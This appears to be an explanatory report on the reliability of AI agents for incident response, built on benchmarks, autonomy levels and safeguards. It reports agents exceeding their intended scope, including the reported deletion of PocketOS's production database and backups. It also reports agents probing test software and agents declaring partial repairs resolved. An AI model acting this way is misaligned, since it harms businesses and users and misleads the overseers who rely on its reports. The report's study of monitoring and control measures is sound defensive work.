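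The study gives good reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how reliable today's operations agents are, because neither benchmark contains operations incidents and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. *DiagDBench* (2026), a database benchmark from November with 454 expert-annotated test cases, also found persistent limits in the agents it tested.

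When a company replaces its agent's model, the agent's average score may rise while its results on one type of failure get worse. The company should therefore suspend the permissions it granted based on the old model's results until the new model passes the same tests.

### Routine incidents and the cost of a failed repair

Most incidents at a particular company may well be routine. If a service has a bad setting every week and a failing disk every few years, an agent that can't diagnose disks could still save engineers a lot of time. As the calculation for Claude Code showed, the mix of incidents can change an agent's average by more than 13 points, and this mix would raise it.

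Whether unattended repair is worthwhile also depends on the cost of failure. Suppose that a successful repair saves *b* minutes of outage compared with waiting for an engineer, and a failed attempt adds *h* minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain per incident is:

gain = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). In a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 81.8% of SREGym's familiar failures and 59.0% of its new ones. If each success saves 20 minutes, the results for three invented costs of failure are:

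| Minutes added by a failed repair | Success rate needed | Average result, familiar failures | Average result, new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 13 minutes saved | 4 minutes saved |
| 60 | 75% | 5 minutes saved | 13 minutes lost |
| 180 | 90% | 16 minutes lost | 62 minutes lost |

When a failed repair adds 60 minutes, the agent saves an average of 2.8 minutes per incident across SREGym's mix of failures. A company that saw only this average would let the agent attempt every repair, but it would save 4.7 minutes per incident by keeping the agent away from new failures. When a failed repair adds 180 minutes, the agent shouldn't repair even familiar failures on its own, however common they are.

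Agents have difficulty recognizing a new failure before acting on it. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed only a third of the new failures, and the agents that encountered the bad disk mistook it for a software problem. A rule that lets an agent repair only routine incidents is therefore weak if the agent decides which incidents are routine.

Limiting the agent's actions is safer because software can enforce the limit even when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, without counting its record in one class toward another. Under this rule, an agent with a good record of restarting services would still need approval to change network rules.

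### Whether agents recognize failure

An agent could hand difficult incidents to an engineer if it could detect when it was failing. But on Incident-Arena, agents that had made only part of the required repair declared the incident resolved 92% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' calibration and discrimination. An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. It has good *discrimination* if it is more confident in its successes than in its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an engineer tell which 30% to check. Calibration alone is therefore not enough for an agent to decide when to call an engineer. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but their discrimination improved only on the customer service tasks. On the assistant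 tasks, some of the newest models discriminated worse than older ones.

An agent may also see an incident where there is none. Even a low rate of such errors can be a large problem, because many alerts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts come from real incidents. An agent that recognizes 80% of those and mistakes 10% of the harmless alerts for incidents would intervene 170 times, 90 of them on a healthy system.

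ORCA-Bench's control tasks test for such false alarms. Traversal developed the benchmark with researchers at Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Its 1,079 tasks are based on six days of monitoring data from an online shop with 19 services, and agents can also read the source code. Traversal's published summary gives no separate score for the control tasks, so the rate of false alarms is unclear, but it reports that the weakest of five models proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations.

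The best model found every cause in 25.3% of the medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with a vague report such as "users are reporting site issues," the best model's accuracy was 10%. Without the source code, every model's accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points. Traversal sells an incident-response product and argues that companies need more than a frontier model, so it has an interest in these low scores.

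An agent doesn't need to know whether it has succeeded if something else checks. For example, a program can send test requests after a repair and call an engineer if too many fail. This would catch many cases where an agent declares success too early.

A check in production is weaker than a benchmark's grader. SREGym's testers planted each fault, so their grader can check for it directly. A company that doesn't know the cause of an incident can confirm only that the service is working again. Its checks should catch a repair that fails at once, but they may miss one that fails at the next restart or surge in traffic.

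### How wrong repairs cause harm

In 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS, disrupting the car rental businesses that relied on it. The user had intended the agent to work only in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as an example of an *action-boundary violation*, in which an agent changes the wrong thing or more than its user intended.

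To measure how often this happens, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 operations and programming tasks and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of model and harness carried out the tasks without asking for approval at each step, and a program compared the system before and after.

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs, but its results table shows that it covers only those in which the agent acted.) Performance suffered most when the target was unclear. The share of the agents' actions that were fully correct fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when several objects fit the description equally well.

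Agents exceeded the intended scope most often when working on live systems. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 37.6% in any other category. Changes to these systems often go through shared routing rules or quotas, so they can affect more than the named target.

These rates don't predict how often a repair agent would overreach. Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of the instructions vague, accepted only one action as correct for each task, and used small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. No one tells an agent responding to an incident which component to change, but it has monitoring data to help it choose. More worryingly, the agents in the study acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when the consequences would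 be contained (65.5%).

Openly destructive commands were much rarer on *InfraBench*. A review of action logs from 515 runs found 27 risky actions, of which 22 were attempts to probe the test software and only three were destructive file operations. The review wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed some harmful actions. An agent can also leave data unprotected without running any command that looks dangerous, and *InfraBench* checks for this separately by inspecting the resulting system.

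Less dramatic harm is more common. On SRE-Marathon, some agents left users worse off than if no agent had intervened.

### What checks and undo can prevent

Stratus tries to limit harm by undoing a failed change before it attempts another, so it can try several repairs without the damage from failed attempts adding up. Undoing changes helps Stratus reach a high repair rate on SREGym. It also reduces the harm from a wrong repair, which is *h* in the calculation above, and so lowers the success rate an agent needs before unattended repair is worthwhile.

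But being able to undo a change helps only if someone or something notices that the change was bad, and some changes, such as deleting records, can't be undone without a backup. Jarmak therefore advises keeping recovery data where the agent can't reach it. A written warning not to touch the backups isn't enough, because the agent can still delete them.

Rolling back software can also cause new problems. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain in *AI in SRE*, an undated account of Google's practice, that a release may contain dozens of unrelated changes, so returning to the previous version could remove a security fix along with the fault. They prefer to turn off the faulty feature or release a small correction.

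Another safeguard is to restrict what the agent can ask for. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can propose only seven kinds of recovery action. Separate software checks the scope of each proposal and looks for conflicts with other actions. If it rejects a proposal, it returns a reason, and the agent can try again up to three times. If deletion isn't one of the seven actions, the agent can't delete a database, however badly it misdiagnoses the incident. It could still choose an allowed action that doesn't help, such as restarting a healthy service while the outage continues.

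### How human administrators compare

Human engineers cause outages too. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted a production database. An agent that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if it makes fewer than the engineers it replaces, so the fair comparison is with engineers working on the same incidents.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DBA-Bench*, made this comparison for database administrators. Their benchmark contains 106 incidents in live PostgreSQL databases, each with its own workload and monitoring data. A *safe pass* requires a measurable recovery, or removal of the fault, without breaking safety rules. Eight automated systems made 848 runs in total, one per incident for each system. These are the rates of safe passes:

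| Group | Safe passes |
|---|---|
| Human administrators | 93.4% |
| Best automated system | 17.9% |
| All automated systems, easy incidents | 19.6% |
| All automated systems, hard incidents | 7.6% |

The best automated system passed 19 of the 106 incidents, and the human administrators passed 99. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Even on easy incidents, the automated systems rarely made safe repairs.

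Averaged over all incidents, the automated systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of runs, repaired the database in 19.6%, and achieved a safe pass in 12.4%. More than a third of their successful repairs therefore did not count as safe, so a test that measured only recovery would have made the systems appear much more dependable.

The human baseline is a high bar, because a general on-call engineer would probably do worse than a database administrator. Some of the automated systems used GPT-5.5, and current models would probably do better. But with humans ahead by 75 points, the fact that people also make mistakes can't justify letting systems like these repair databases unattended.

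For other kinds of incident, the comparison could favor agents. SREGym and Incident-Arena have no human baseline, so their scores don't show whether an agent is better or worse than the engineer who would otherwise respond. A less accurate agent may still be worth using because it can start within seconds at any hour. But if a company runs copies of one agent across hundreds of services, a single blind spot would affect all of them.

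### Choosing how much authority to give

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy that Google uses for operations agents:

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the change | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L1 | Agent | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2 | Agent | Engineer | Agent |
| L3 | Agent | Agent, for well-defined incidents | Agent |
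| L4 | Agent | Agent, including for novel incidents | Agent |

The most cautious policy that still uses an agent is diagnosis only, or L1. A wrong diagnosis can waste an engineer's time, but it changes nothing in the system. Google tested this policy by comparing incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause. The hypothesis reduced the average time to mitigation by 10%. Google also credits its AI-powered investigation dashboards with a reduction of about 44% on the incidents they support, but that figure is harder to interpret because those incidents may be easier to investigate than the rest.

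Vendors' claims can be much larger. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford say that Datadog's agent reduces the time to resolve incidents "by up to 95%." They don't explain how they measured this, and "up to" describes only the best case.

Repair with approval, or L2, lets the agent prepare a change and carry it out once an engineer agrees. For example, Datadog's tool for network devices identifies a configuration change to reverse, and an engineer can start the rollback with one click. The engineer can catch a mistake before it does harm, but only if they understand the proposal. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but an engineer who approves almost everything may stop reading closely. Approval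 works better when the agent shows the exact change and the evidence for it, and when the system cannot proceed after a refusal.

L3 is the most permissive policy that the evidence could support at present. It limits autonomy to the types of failure and action that the company has tested. Google's AI Operator works at this level for minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It investigates an alert, chooses a repair and waits to see whether the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again, and if it can't find the cause, it hands its notes to an engineer. A cleared alert is a weak sign of success, for the same reason that repeated restarts can pass some ITBench problems.

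AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each proposed action to separate control software, which tests the action without applying it, confirms that it relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicts with other work. If the risk is unusually high, the software requires an engineer to approve an action that the agent could normally take alone. For example, taking a group of servers out of service may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak demand. Engineers can also stop all agent actions at once with an emergency control.

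The number of tests needed before granting L3 authority depends on how rare failures have to be. If an agent passes every one of *n* independent tests, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *f* is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

An agent must succeed 29 times in a row to show a failure rate below 10%, and 299 times to show one below 1%. The tests must also be different incidents of the same type, because repeating one incident measures only the agent's consistency on it, as pass^k does. SREGym has 90 problems, so even a perfect score couldn't show a failure rate below 1% for any single type of failure. A company would need to add many incidents of its own.

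### Evidence from production

Several companies already use AI agents for operations in production, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software. To make the agents more dependable, the companies base the agents' conclusions on data from tools, constrain how the agents work and define safety properties they must respect. But published evidence from production is scarce. Of the surveyed studies whose type of evidence was clear, only 15.8% report results from production. That figure covers all the survey's topics, many of which don't involve agents.

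Google, which built the agents, reports that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents but gives neither a success rate nor a count of harmful actions. The time Google saved with its diagnostic tools is also weak evidence that agents can make repairs unattended, because an engineer could still reject a bad suggestion.

An independent trial could randomly assign incidents to an engineer alone, an engineer with an agent's diagnosis, or an agent that needs approval to act. It would measure recovery time, relapses and harmful changes separately for each type of failure. A company could then give the agent limited autonomy on the types of failure where engineers almost never had to reject or correct its repairs.
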